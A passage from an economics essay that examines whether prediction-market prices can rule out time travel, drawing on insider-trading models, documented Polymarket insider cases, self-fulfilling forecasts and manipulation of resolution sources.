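Awad says that no contract in the historical record has jumped to $0 or $1 at the opening and stayed there. This claim covers hundreds of thousands of contracts, but Awad did not analyse a dataset to support it, and the only figure is a sketch of two typical price paths. Awad acknowledges this and remarks that the pattern would be "immediately obvious if it existed". The paper's tone is partly comic. Nemiroff and Wilson, whose research Awad cites, did search internet queries and social media posts for mentions of events that the public had not yet heard of, and found none.

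A search for prices of exactly $0 or $1 on Kalshi or Polymarket would find nothing even if time travellers traded there every day, because traders cannot quote those prices. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025 and report that traders could quote prices only from 1 cent to 99 cents. If a traveller had bought every share on offer, the data would show 99 cents, a price that ordinary traders also pay for near-certainties. Kalshi has since introduced price steps as fine as a hundredth of a cent near the two ends of the range in some markets. Polymarket's usual step is 1 cent.

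Prices close to $0 and $1 are very common and can occur without time travel. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from the last ten days of trading, counting both sides of each contract. About two thirds were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more. Much of the news is already out by then, but plenty of contracts also start near $0 or $1. In a field of thirty candidates, most of the Yes shares ought to cost a few cents from the first day. A contract on whether a snowstorm will hit Miami in July should also open near $0.

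A price at or near 0 or 100 cents is informative only when public information left the outcome uncertain at the time, the price was extreme from the first trades, and it correctly indicated the outcome. The final digit of an official statistic would make a good test. Nobody can forecast it, so a contract on each of the ten digits should open at about 10 cents. If the contract on the correct digit opened at 99 cents, that would need an explanation.

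One such case could be luck or a mistyped order, but repeated cases would soon rule out both. If someone picked sides at random in twenty even-money contracts and pushed each price to 99 cents, they would be right on all twenty about once in a million attempts. Dishonest officials would be harder to rule out, because someone who can choose the statistic or see it early would produce the same pattern as a time traveller.

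Researchers could run this test now. *Opening Wide, Moving Fast* (Jörnell, Perez and Saguillo) draws on a public dataset of 734,790 Polymarket markets and 568,590,741 trades from November 2022 to March 2026. The dataset gives the time, price and size of each trade, and the outcome where available. A researcher could pick out causally inert events, compare the first trades with bookmakers' odds or weather forecasts from the same hour, and count the extreme prices that the public information did not justify. They would have to discard contracts that opened after the answer was known. Insiders and mistakes would probably account for the few odd cases, but that needs to be checked.

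The same study shows why opening prices are a poor place to look for unclaimed profit. Jörnell and colleagues examined about 160,000 contracts from their first trade onward. Each contract began with an empty order book, and at the first trade the typical gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer was 3 cents in sports, 8 cents in politics and 21 cents in contracts on the economy. In about a fifth of the politics contracts, the highest bid for a Yes share was 15 cents or less and the lowest offer was 85 cents or more.

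The midpoint of such a pair of offers can easily be 50 cents, even though nobody was selling at that price. A time traveller who knew that Yes would win could have gained at most 15 cents a share, on a small number of shares. A price between 0 and 100 cents is therefore evidence of an unclaimed profit only if shares were for sale near that price.

### Who earns the profit when the price jumps at once

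The traveller in Awad's argument moves the price by trading for profit. But if a contract is priced at $1 from its first moment, nobody can profit by buying it, so the traveller has no financial reason to make the trades that were supposed to move the price.

A time traveller seeking profit would have little reason to open a new contract at 99 cents, even knowing that Yes will win. Polymarket sets no initial price, so the first one comes from a matched pair of Yes and No bids. If the traveller immediately bids 99 cents for Yes, the trade happens only if somebody else pays 1 cent for No, and the traveller gains 1 cent a share, nearly the smallest gain possible. If the traveller waits for someone to bid 40 cents for No, the gain is 40 cents a share.

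The payout on a winning share is guaranteed, as Awad says, but a traveller's profit is the payout minus the purchase price, which depends on how much other traders have noticed. This undermines Awad's claim that a traveller gains nothing from concealment. In the politics contracts that Jörnell and colleagues studied, 41 shares were typically on offer at the best price at the time of the first trade. A traveller who bought them at 60 cents each would make $16.40. Popular contracts attract far more money later. On Kalshi, the busiest tenth of contracts drew an average of about $526,000 each over their lives, according to Bürgi and colleagues. A traveller who wanted money would try to collect some of it before revealing the answer, perhaps by trading gradually.

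A second difficulty comes from the single timeline. Before leaving, the traveller can look up the price history, and in a single timeline that history already includes whatever the traveller did. If the contract stood at 99 cents from the start, the records show that the trip earned almost nothing, so there was little reason to go. But if nobody goes, the price is interior and a large profit is waiting. (Gans's paper uses a related idea, that later travellers pre-empt earlier ones.)

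Reinganum's zero interest rate has the same problem, since nobody earns anything from deposits that pay no interest. In an ordinary market, the threat of arbitrage alone can hold a price steady, because sellers know what their goods are worth and refuse to sell for less. Here the other traders do not know the result, so the price stays at 99 cents only while somebody who does know keeps an order open at that price.

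If time travel is free, a traveller might trade for the last cent of profit, so the price of a winning contract could get very close to $1. If a trip costs money, travellers stop coming once the remaining profit no longer covers the cost, and the price can stop well short of $1. How far short depends on how many contracts a traveller can exploit in one trip. Half the Kalshi contracts in Bürgi and colleagues' data attracted less than about $9,000 each in total stakes, so a $10,000 trip would never pay for itself on one of those alone. But the 46,282 contracts together attracted about $2.9 billion, which would cover a very expensive machine.

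### What an interior price excludes

Suppose, despite these difficulties, that all four assumptions would hold for a particular contract if single-timeline travel were possible. Suppose too that the contract concerns a causally inert event and that shares are for sale at 60 cents at noon on 10 July. Then nobody at any point in the future of our timeline can bring knowledge of the result to that market by then.

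The exclusion covers a time machine built a million years from now as well as one built next year. It also covers a device that can only send a short message back by a few weeks, because a message containing the result is enough to trade on. Many contracts keep interior prices until shortly before they resolve, so similar observations made at the last minute would exclude messages sent back by an hour or less.

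An interior price is compatible with travel into the future, travel to times and places that have no market, and closed timelike curves in a distant galaxy. More importantly, the broad exclusion is only as secure as the four assumptions. If the traveller would trade slowly or skip this contract, a price of 60 cents does not rule out any kind of time travel.

Awad's argument also needs an unusual kind of market efficiency. Weak-form and semi-strong efficiency are not enough, because 60 cents can be the correct price given the public news even if a time traveller knows the answer. The price must be $0 or $1 only if the information it reflects includes the outcome itself.

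Strong-form efficiency comes closest to the assumption Awad needs, because a traveller's memories are private information once the traveller has arrived. But it usually covers only facts that somebody alive today already knows. Awad has to extend it to facts that nobody in the present could know without a visit from the future, and the extended version has to hold from the first trade. If share prices don't fully reflect what company directors know, contract prices could also fail to reflect what a time traveller knows.

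## Whether informed traders would show in the price

The absence of a profit is evidence only if someone who knew the outcome would reveal it by trading. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether informed traders, usually company insiders, reveal what they know in this way. Their models suggest that a trader with unique knowledge does best to reveal it slowly. Recent insider-trading cases on Polymarket provide real prices to compare with the models.

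### One insider among many other traders

The standard model comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In it, a single insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers take the other side of these orders and compete until they break even on average. They see the total of the orders but not who placed them, so a burst of buying could come from the insider or from noise traders.

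In the one-round version, the price starts at *p*₀ and the true value is *v*. The insider orders

*x* = β(*v* − *p*₀), with β = σ/√Σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order and Σ is the variance of *v*, a measure of how uncertain everyone else is at the start. The market makers then set the price at

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*), with λ = √Σ/(2σ),

where *u* is the noise traders' order. The insider therefore trades in proportion to the mispricing, and the price responds linearly to total orders. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, found that a unique linear solution also exists when the traders and the market makers have almost any pattern of overlapping information.

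The insider limits their order because a larger one raises the price they pay. An order of *x* shares earns (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x* on average, which is highest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ). At that size the price moves, on average, halfway from *p*₀ to *v*. The variance of *v* given the price is then Σ/2, half its initial value. Extra noise trading doesn't change that fraction. If noise traders double their orders, the insider doubles theirs too and earns twice as much.

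Suppose the July weather contract trades at 60 cents and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that Yes will win buys about 816 shares, expecting to pay 80 cents a share and earn about $163. Buying about 1,590 shares would raise the expected price to 99 cents but reduce the expected profit to about $16. These figures are only a rough guide, because Kyle assumes that *v* follows a normal distribution and the contract pays either $0 or $1.

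When there are many rounds, Kyle's insider spreads the trades out. In the limit of continuous trading, the price comes to reflect the information at a constant rate and reaches the true value only as trading ends. To everyone else, the price looks like a random walk with no trend to exploit. One careful insider would therefore produce the same path that Awad takes as a sign that nobody knew the outcome, with prices that wander between $0 and $1 and settle near the end.

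### When the asset is worth 0 or 1

Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, studied an insider who trades an asset worth either 0 or 1, the same payoff as a binary contract. The asset's value is announced at a random time. In one version of the model, market makers see each order separately. Trading at predictable times would reveal the insider, so they trade at random times, and their orders arrive mixed in with everyone else's. As the uninformed orders become smaller and more frequent, this version converges to Kyle's model.

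A simplified calculation shows that the insider gets better prices by trading rarely. Suppose each order is for one share, noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell, and market makers know what fraction of orders comes from the insider. If 20% do, a buy order is 1.5 times as likely when Yes will win as when it won't, so a market maker who starts at 60 cents must charge 69 cents for the next share. If only 5% do, the market maker must charge 62 cents.

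On average, the price reaches 99 cents after 55 orders when the insider places 20% of them, and after 840 when the insider places 5%. By then, the insider has bought about 11 shares in the first case and 42 in the second. The price never reaches $1 before the announcement, because noise traders could have produced any finite run of buy orders by chance.

The random date also means that the insider doesn't have to rush to make every profitable trade by a particular day, a point made in *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, a later paper with a similar assumption. A time traveller would know the date even if nobody else did, and in that respect would be closer to Kyle's insider, whose trading ends at a known time.

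### Hiding on an inert event

Awad accepts, citing Kyle's model, that a traveller might trade quietly on causally sensitive events, whose outcomes can change when people see the price. For causally inert events, Awad sees no reason to hide, because the winning share pays $1 whatever other people notice. But the insider in Kyle's model hides only to buy more cheaply, since the asset's value is settled before trading begins and nothing the insider does can change it.

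Suppose an order book has 100 Yes shares for sale at each of 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents. A traveller who knows that the weather station's reading will pass 35 °C could buy all 400 at once. They could also buy the cheapest 100, wait a day for new sellers to replace that offer, and repeat until they have 400.

| How the traveller buys 400 shares | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 75 cents | $100 |
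| 100 a day, with new offers at 60 cents each day | 60 cents | $160 |
| 100 a day, with new offers 5 cents higher each day | 67.5 cents | $130 |

The temperature on 24 July is the same in all three cases. Waiting is more profitable as long as the new offers rise by less than 10 cents a day.

Buying quickly would be better if the traveller had only a few minutes, or if the news were about to come out. A traveller who can choose when to arrive can avoid both problems. On a contract that stays open for months, we should expect them to buy gradually and leave the price between $0 and $1 for most of that time.

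### Rivals with the same knowledge

The argument that an informed trader would stay hidden assumes that the trader has no informed competitors. If two people know the outcome, each risks the other buying the underpriced shares first. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) extends Kyle's many-round model to several insiders who know the same thing. In the extended model, the insiders compete aggressively and reveal most of their information very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

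Competition among insiders brings the price closer to the true value, even in one round of trading. If *n* insiders each choose their order to maximise their own profit, the price moves on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way to the true value. If the price starts at 60 cents and the true value is 100 cents, one insider moves it on average to 80 cents, two to about 87 and nine to 96.

The best defence of Awad's prediction is that if time machines were common, many travellers could look up the same results and would compete to trade a contract on an inert event. But Awad claimed that the contract test improves on Reinganum's argument from interest rates because it needs only one traveller. If the price jumps only when travellers compete, the test requires a competitive industry, as Reinganum's argument does. A single traveller making many trips would not create that competition, and neither would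 a government that controlled every machine. Prices near the middle of the range are therefore better evidence against widespread time travel than against a single machine.

Competition also reduces informed traders' reward for entering the market. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) described the general problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would profit from paying to collect it, so people would stop collecting it and prices could no longer reflect it. In their solution, prices reflect information only partially, which leaves enough profit to cover the cost of gathering it.

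Suppose a traveller must earn at least $50 from each contract, including the weather contract, to cover the cost of a trip, and the price responds to orders as before. One traveller would earn $163 from the weather contract, two would earn about $73 each, and three about $41 each. So two travellers would come, a third would stay at home, and the average price would be about 87 cents. Enough rivals would arrive to bring the price close to $1 only if trips were almost free.

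### Insider trades on Polymarket and Kalshi

People with advance knowledge of an event already trade on prediction markets. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far the price moved before the public found out.

The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. In the hours before, six new Polymarket accounts bought Yes shares in a contract on whether a strike would happen by that date, some for as little as 10 cents, and together made about $1.2 million. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one of these accounts, "Magamyman", first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. That account made about $553,000.

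*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that the same contract had traded at 20 cents a week earlier. Many people in the armed forces must have learned of the plan during that week, yet the price was slightly lower an hour before the news than it had been at the start. Traders did expect a strike eventually, but they did not know the date. When the contract was at 20 cents, the one for a strike by 31 March traded at 63 cents and the one for a strike by 31 December at 75.

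Trading on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 followed a similar course. Mitts and Ofir report that an account called "Burdensome-Mix" made about $485,000 from $38,500. Their figures imply that it bought more than half a million shares at an average of only 7 or 8 cents each. They place its largest trades hours before the operation was announced. *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (Jindra and Golemac, 2026) puts the largest only minutes before and the total profit at nearly $400,000.

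In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to make $409,881 on thirteen Polymarket trades, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, puts his stake at $33,000, so he would have paid about 8 cents a share on average.

Other cases involve smaller groups with private knowledge. Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and a military reservist over bets on wartime operations. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach) describes an account that won about $150,000 in total on seven bets, all successful, on questions such as whether Israel would attack Iran on Friday. Another trader made more than $1 million by predicting Google's unpublished list of the year's top searches, and in June 2026 US authorities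 charged a Google employee over winnings of that size (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). A user called "romanticpaul" bought heavily in the days before Taylor Swift announced her engagement.

Mitts and Ofir found most of the documented suspicious trading on Polymarket. Kalshi is reviewing a handful of small bets on the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). Trades of that size would barely move a price even if the traders knew the answer.

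Insider-trading cases that make the news are a biased sample, because an insider makes a large profit only if the price is still low. If insiders had pushed the Iran contract to 90 cents a week early, journalists might have praised the market's foresight. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from events instead of suspicious profits. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, and dated each by the first public report. A day beforehand, prices were on the correct side of 50 cents for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study. Central banks announce their meeting dates and usually hint at their decisions, while armies try to keep their plans secret. Perhaps nobody knew about some of the missed events a day ahead, but a military strike normally takes longer than that to prepare.

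Fan and colleagues also found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, rather than whether it would. This matters because insiders seem to profit mainly from timing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts with a deadline. A small group of large accounts makes money by betting on dates, but Fan and colleagues found that no group's trades helped predict an event within days once the current price was known.

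Broader searches also suggest that prices do not fully reflect inside information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets on military events won 52% of the time. Long shots should lose more often than they win, so those prices were too low, although many of the bets may have depended on the same few events. Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 account-market pairs between February 2024 and February 2026. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits. Mitts and Ofir used profitability as one of their five signals for flagging, so some of that success comes from the selection.

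Informed traders generally move prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues in which 3.14% of Polymarket accounts produced most of the movement toward correct prices. Individual moves are small. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), a typical unexpected burst of orders moved the price permanently by about 0.15 percentage points, and temporarily by slightly more than another 0.15 points.

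In one respect, informed traders are less hidden on Polymarket than in Kyle's model, because the public can see which account made each trade. An insider can open a new account, as the six Iran traders did, but other people may still notice the bets and copy them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets, warns that if speculators can spot insider bets in real time, foreign militaries can too.

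A time traveller could move the price much further than these insiders could. A soldier may learn the plan late, have little money and fear prison, while a traveller could start trading on the day the contract opens and reinvest the winnings. The insider cases still show that a contract can trade at 17 cents while somebody knows it will pay $1.

### Reasons to stay at home

The price would also look ordinary if no traveller ever came. Gans has argued since 2008 that nobody would pay to build a time machine for profit, because they would foresee losing the profit to someone who copied it. If an inventor went back to bet against airline shares before September 2001, somebody else would eventually copy the machine, look for the most profitable opportunity in the past and get there first. The inventor would find the profit gone and still have to pay for the machine.

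In 2025 Gans turned the idea into a short article in *Economics Letters*, "The Efficient Market Hypothesis When Time Travel Is Possible". (Awad's reference list has it under a different title and different authors.) Gans asked OpenAI's o1-pro model for a formal model and a proof, then checked them. He concludes that markets would still be efficient if time travel were possible.

Pre-emption is compatible with two price paths, and Gans's own account of the article does not specify which one to expect. If machines exist and trips are free, each traveller tries to arrive before the others, until even the first trades after the market opens reflect the outcome and the price is $0 or $1, as Awad predicts. If machines are expensive and inventors expect to be pre-empted, nobody builds one, and prices move only with ordinary news. Both paths are efficient, but relative to different sets of information.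 Gans's 2008 conclusion leads to the second path, so anyone who accepts it should expect prices between $0 and $1 even if physics permits time travel.

The argument has a gap that resembles the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. If fear of pre-emption stops everyone from building a machine, nobody can pre-empt the first inventor, who could then make a fortune. The argument also covers only machines built for profit. Gans makes an exception for tourism, and Reinganum's physicists with research grants would be another. Finally, Gans describes an inventor who arrives in a past that others have "already altered". In the single timeline that Awad assumes, the past cannot change, so the earliest trader keeps the profit.

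*The Economics of Time Travel* puts the weight on cost instead. Mills argues that travellers will come only if the energy for the trip costs less than what they expect to gain, and that the main thing our era could offer them is knowledge they have lost. The condition is

cost of energy < P(knowledge lost) × P(knowledge critical) × value of recovering it.

When one of the two probabilities is high, the other tends to be low. If a civilisation depends on some piece of knowledge, many people and records will contain it, so it is unlikely to disappear. Mills gives one exception, a material in US nuclear warheads called "fogbank". The United States kept the recipe so secret that engineers later needed more than a decade to rediscover it.

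Mills doubts that market profits would tempt anyone. Global capitalism is about a century old, and a visitor from the 41st millennium might have no use for dollars. The money would also buy little of the energy Mills has in mind, which might require a civilisation able to use all the sunlight reaching its planet, or more. Fan and colleagues put the face value of all shares traded on Polymarket up to September 2026 at about $110 billion. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would buy about two and a half days of the world's current energy use.

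This objection is serious for expensive travel by people but weaker for cheap devices that only send back a few digits. It also has to hold for everyone in the future, since a single collector of old dollars would be an exception.

In *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, Jackson (2025) offers a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Jackson classifies possible histories by the number of time machines ever built in them. Travellers keep altering the past, and each alteration is equally likely to raise or lower that number by one. Histories with more machines change faster, while a history with none cannot change because nobody can travel back to alter it. The number therefore rises and falls until it reaches zero, where it stays. People who don't travel see only the final version, in which no one ever builds a machine. The novelist Larry Niven proposed the same idea informally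 in 1971.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because any random process of this kind, with a finite number of states and one that it can enter but never leave, must end in that state. Jackson acknowledges that history might settle with machines still in it if a future government could stop all further changes. The process also needs unlimited time. Like Gans's argument about the inventor, this one depends on travellers being able to rewrite the past, so it gives no reason for them to be absent from a single fixed timeline.

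### Branching histories and machines not yet built

Travellers might also arrive in a different history from ours. In branching models, going back creates a new branch, and the traveller's trades move prices only there. *Wormhole Time Machines and Multiple Histories* (2021) explains why physicists take such models seriously. If a traveller could go back and destroy the time machine before using it, a single history would contradict itself. Physicists can avoid this by supposing that time travel is impossible, that travellers can never change anything, or that the altered events belong to another history. Stephen Hawking conjectured that time travel is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

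Awad replies that branching time travel lies outside science because, from within any one branch, it looks the same as no time travel. This goes too far, since people in a branch where a traveller arrived could see the strange prices or meet the traveller. Our ordinary prices show only that we are not in a branch with a visible arrival. How much that counts against the hypothesis depends on how common such branches would be. The absence of a clear trace would halve the odds of the hypothesis if travellers left one in half the histories like ours, but would barely change them if travellers did so in one history in a billion.

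Awad also objects that branching needs a coincidence, since every branch we can observe happens to have no visitors. But we can observe only one branch, so the coincidence need not be large.

A more damaging objection to the argument about missing arbitrageurs, raised by several of Art Carden's readers, is that a time machine may not be able to take anyone back to before it began to work. The wormhole designs that physicists have studied have this limit. If every possible machine has it and the first starts working in 2200, no traveller can reach a market in 2026, and today's prices would be the same whether or not anybody will build one.

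Unlike a story about travellers who dislike money, this explanation has a consequence people could check. Once the first machine works, travellers could reach markets open from then on, and prices might begin to behave as Awad predicts. The limit does not rule out travel to our markets through a natural wormhole that had existed for millions of years, or through one built long ago by another civilisation.

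Mills also lists the obstacle that a machine might move people through time but not through space, so they would arrive in empty space because the Earth would have moved on. This obstacle assumes a fixed background against which a place stays the same while the Earth moves, and relativity has no such background.

### A party and an internet search

Two other experiments looked for time travellers without using prices. One was a party that Hawking held in Cambridge on 28 June 2009, which nobody attended. He sent the invitation afterwards, hoping it would survive until somebody invented a time machine.

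Hawking's party avoids the main difficulty in Kyle's model, because a guest would have no reason to hide and Hawking would have seen them at once. But it required a traveller who had heard of the party, wanted to attend and could reach one room on one afternoon. Awad stresses the last condition, arguing that an arbitrary event would almost never lie on a closed timelike curve. This is sound for a universe with a few isolated wormholes, but Awad also applies it to the rotating universe that Kurt Gödel described in 1949, which is the same everywhere and has such curves through every event.

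Nemiroff and Wilson searched the internet for mentions of events before they happened, and also found nothing. A time traveller who traded patiently enough not to visibly move the price might still have carelessly searched for a name before it was publicly known. The internet search therefore covers some of the cases that prices miss, but it would not catch a traveller who was careful or never went online.

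Using these tests together adds more evidence than ten thousand extra contracts would, because the tests fail for different reasons. A traveller with no interest in money might go to a party, and one who avoids parties might leave a trace online. However, none of the tests could detect a traveller whose time machine cannot reach dates before it was built.

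## Events the price cannot influence and events it can

Awad's test uses only contracts on causally inert events, whose outcomes would be the same at any price. Let *P* be the path of a contract's price from opening to resolution, and let ω(*P*) be the outcome that follows. For the July weather contract, ω(*P*) is the same for every path because trading does not affect the temperature at the station. For a causally sensitive event, ω(*P*) can differ between paths. Awad's main example is an election. If a contract on a candidate opened at 99 cents, donors might redirect their money, journalists might change their coverage and some supporters might not vote.

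### A time traveller bets on an election

To bet on an inert event, which the price cannot influence, a time traveller only needs to know the result. If the event is sensitive to the price, that result must also still happen after the bet is placed. The traveller needs a price that leads to the outcome that justifies it, known in mathematics as a fixed point. Awad describes three cases.

In the first case, the price doesn't change the outcome. A candidate with a 20-point lead still wins after the price jumps to $1, so that price is correct and stays there.

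In the second case, a price at either extreme brings about the opposite result. For example, a price of $1 might make the candidate's supporters complacent, so that the candidate loses, while a price of $0 might make the other side complacent, so that the candidate wins. Awad applies the physicist Igor Novikov's self-consistency principle, which allows only histories that do not contradict themselves. The traveller then either cannot trade or has to leave the price between $0 and $1. Awad describes that intermediate price as a mixed-strategy equilibrium, meaning that somebody randomises, but randomising isn't necessary. If the candidate loses only when the price passes 90 cents, the traveller can buy until the price reaches 89 cents and stop.

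In the third case, a traveller may conceal their trading because a conspicuous price could change the result or attract attention. Trading gradually to get a better price is a separate motive, which also applies to events the price cannot influence.

Awad assumes a single timeline, so the result the traveller remembers already includes any effect of their trades. This conflicts with Awad's introduction to the problem, which suggests that the result in the "original timeline" might not hold in the timeline that the trade modifies. The three cases are better understood as a list of the histories that could occur without contradiction.

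Only the first case produces a price of $0 or $1. If an election contract trades at 60 cents, time travel may be impossible, or the election may belong to one of the other two cases. Nobody can rerun the election at a different price to find out which. In the earlier Bayesian example, a trace would appear with probability 0.18 if the claim were true. If only a third of elections were robust enough to allow a trace, that probability would fall to 0.06, and a missing trace would multiply the odds of the claim by 0.94 instead of 0.82.

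An inert event always has one consistent extreme price because the result is the same whatever traders do, which is why Awad considers the prediction clean. A time traveller might still stay away or buy gradually, but a defender of time travel cannot also argue that the trade would have changed the result.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists studied a more ordinary version of this problem long before Awad. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a published forecast can be correct if people react to it. If a forecaster announces a high wheat price for next year, farmers plant more wheat and the price turns out lower, while a low forecast has the opposite effect. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that if the reaction is continuous and the price stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast will still be right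 after farmers respond to it.

Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). Some voters switch to the predicted winner and others to the predicted loser. A pollster who understood these reactions could, in principle, publish a forecast that would still be correct after voters reacted to it.

The proof is short for a binary contract. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event when the price is *p*. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, *f*(*p*) is at least *p* when the price is $0 and at most *p* when it is $1. If *f* has no jumps, *f*(*p*) must therefore equal *p* at some price in that range. At that price, the contract's expected payoff equals its price, so risk-neutral traders have no reason to move it.

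Three invented contracts show how this works:

- A candidate attracts more donations when a win looks likely, so the probability of winning is 0.3 + 0.4*p*.
- People take more precautions when a large flu outbreak looks likely, so its probability is 0.8 − 0.6*p*.
- A bank has a 0.9 probability of failing, but officials step in if the price of the contract on its failure reaches 50 cents, which cuts the probability to 0.1.

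| Price of Yes | Candidate wins | Large outbreak | Bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 38% | 68% | 90% |
| 40 cents | 46% | 56% | 90% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 60 cents | 54% | 44% | 10% |
| 80 cents | 62% | 32% | 10% |

For the candidate, *p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p* gives 0.6*p* = 0.3, so the consistent price is 0.5. For the outbreak, *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p* gives 1.6*p* = 0.8, so the consistent price is also 0.5, even though a higher price makes the candidate's win more likely and the outbreak less likely. Nobody could tell from a price of 50 cents whether there was feedback, or which kind.

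The difference matters when traders make a mistake. If they push both contracts to 60 cents, the candidate's chance rises to 54% and the chance of an outbreak falls to 44%, so the first contract is overpriced by 6 cents and the second by 16. Calibration therefore overstates the traders' judgement when prices are partly self-fulfilling and understates it when they are partly self-defeating. If the feedback were strong enough that *f*(*p*) = *p* for every *p*, any price the traders set would be correct.

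The bank contract has no consistent price. Traders buy at 49 cents, when the contract is worth 90 cents, and sell at 50 cents, when it is worth 10 cents. The proof doesn't apply because the probability of failure jumps from above the price to below it without ever equaling it. Officials could restore a consistent price by responding gradually. If the chance of a rescue rose steadily from zero at 40 cents to certainty at 60 cents, the probability of failure in that range would be 2.5 − 4*p*. The consistent price would then be 50 cents, and officials would rescue the bank half the time at that price.

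A jump in the other direction can create more than one consistent price. Suppose depositors withdraw their money when the price reaches 50 cents, which raises the bank's chance of failure from 10% to 90%. Prices of 10 cents and 90 cents are then both correct. A trader who pushed the price from 10 cents to 50 could cause the failure they were betting on.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies officials who act on prices. A bank supervisor might watch a bank's share price and intervene when it drops. But if traders expect a rescue, the price may not drop, and the supervisor can't tell a healthy bank from a troubled one that traders expect to be rescued. The paper finds that officials learn more from prices when they also have information of their own. A prediction-market contract on a bank, trading at 50 cents, is hard to interpret for the same reason,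 because its price may reflect the bank's condition, the expected response of officials, or both.

The examples also show that Awad's second case is narrower than it first appears, because an extreme price is impossible only if people's reactions to it completely rule out the outcome it indicates. At a price of $1, the flu outbreak still has a 20% chance of happening, so a history in which a time traveller pushes the price to $1 and the outbreak happens anyway is unlikely but consistent.

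### Traders who can decide the outcome

In Awad's function, the outcome depends on the price. A trader who owns enough shares also has a reason to interfere with the event, even if nobody else looks at the price.

Suppose a trader holds 10,000 No shares in the contract on the bank when Yes is at 45 cents. The shares will be worth about $1,000 without a rescue and about $9,000 with one. The trader buys 2,000 Yes shares at an average of 47.5 cents, or $950 in total, which pushes the price to 50 cents. The officials step in, and the Yes shares fall in value to $200. The trader loses $750 on them, but the No shares are worth about $8,000 more than they would have been without a rescue.

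Some people can decide the outcome directly. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated whether prediction markets reward decision-makers for betting on a surprising action and then taking it. One suggested that the problem would correct itself, because traders would allow for the possibility and leave less profit. Another replied that the incentive would weaken but not disappear.

A market price can influence an event if someone who controls the event can trade on it. Suppose a minister is expected to sign a treaty, and refusing would do the minister political damage worth $5,000. The minister can secretly buy 10,000 Yes or No shares in a market on refusal without moving the price. If a Yes share costs *p* dollars and pays $1 if the minister refuses, the minister gains 10,000(1 − *p*) − 5,000 dollars by buying Yes and refusing, or 10,000*p* dollars by buying No and signing. These gains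 are equal when *p* is 0.25, so the minister refuses if the price is lower and signs if it is higher.

As with the bank, no price is consistent if the minister's response is predictable. At exactly 25 cents, though, the minister is indifferent and could refuse a quarter of the time, which would make the price correct. The market would then have created a 25% chance of refusal for a treaty the minister would otherwise have signed. A price of 40 cents would guarantee a signature, so it would be 40 cents too high.

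The minister profits at every price, so anyone trading against the minister loses and would do well to stop. One of the blog's readers predicts that contracts that depend on a central decision-maker will attract little money and become inaccurate.

### Changing the record

A contract on an event that its price cannot influence can still be vulnerable to manipulation. It pays according to its resolution source, and people may be able to change that measurement, report or vote even if they cannot change the event.

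An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Schneier writes in *Hacking Polymarket* (2026) that gamblers threatened the journalist because his story was being used to verify an event. No price could affect the strikes, which had already happened, but the story could still be changed.

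Traders may be able to manipulate the measurement or vote that settles a market. In Paris, the suspected target was a thermometer. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed Polymarket results. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, relying on a friend's experience as a voter, claims that buying control of the vote would cost much less than the sums that depend on it.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

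In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

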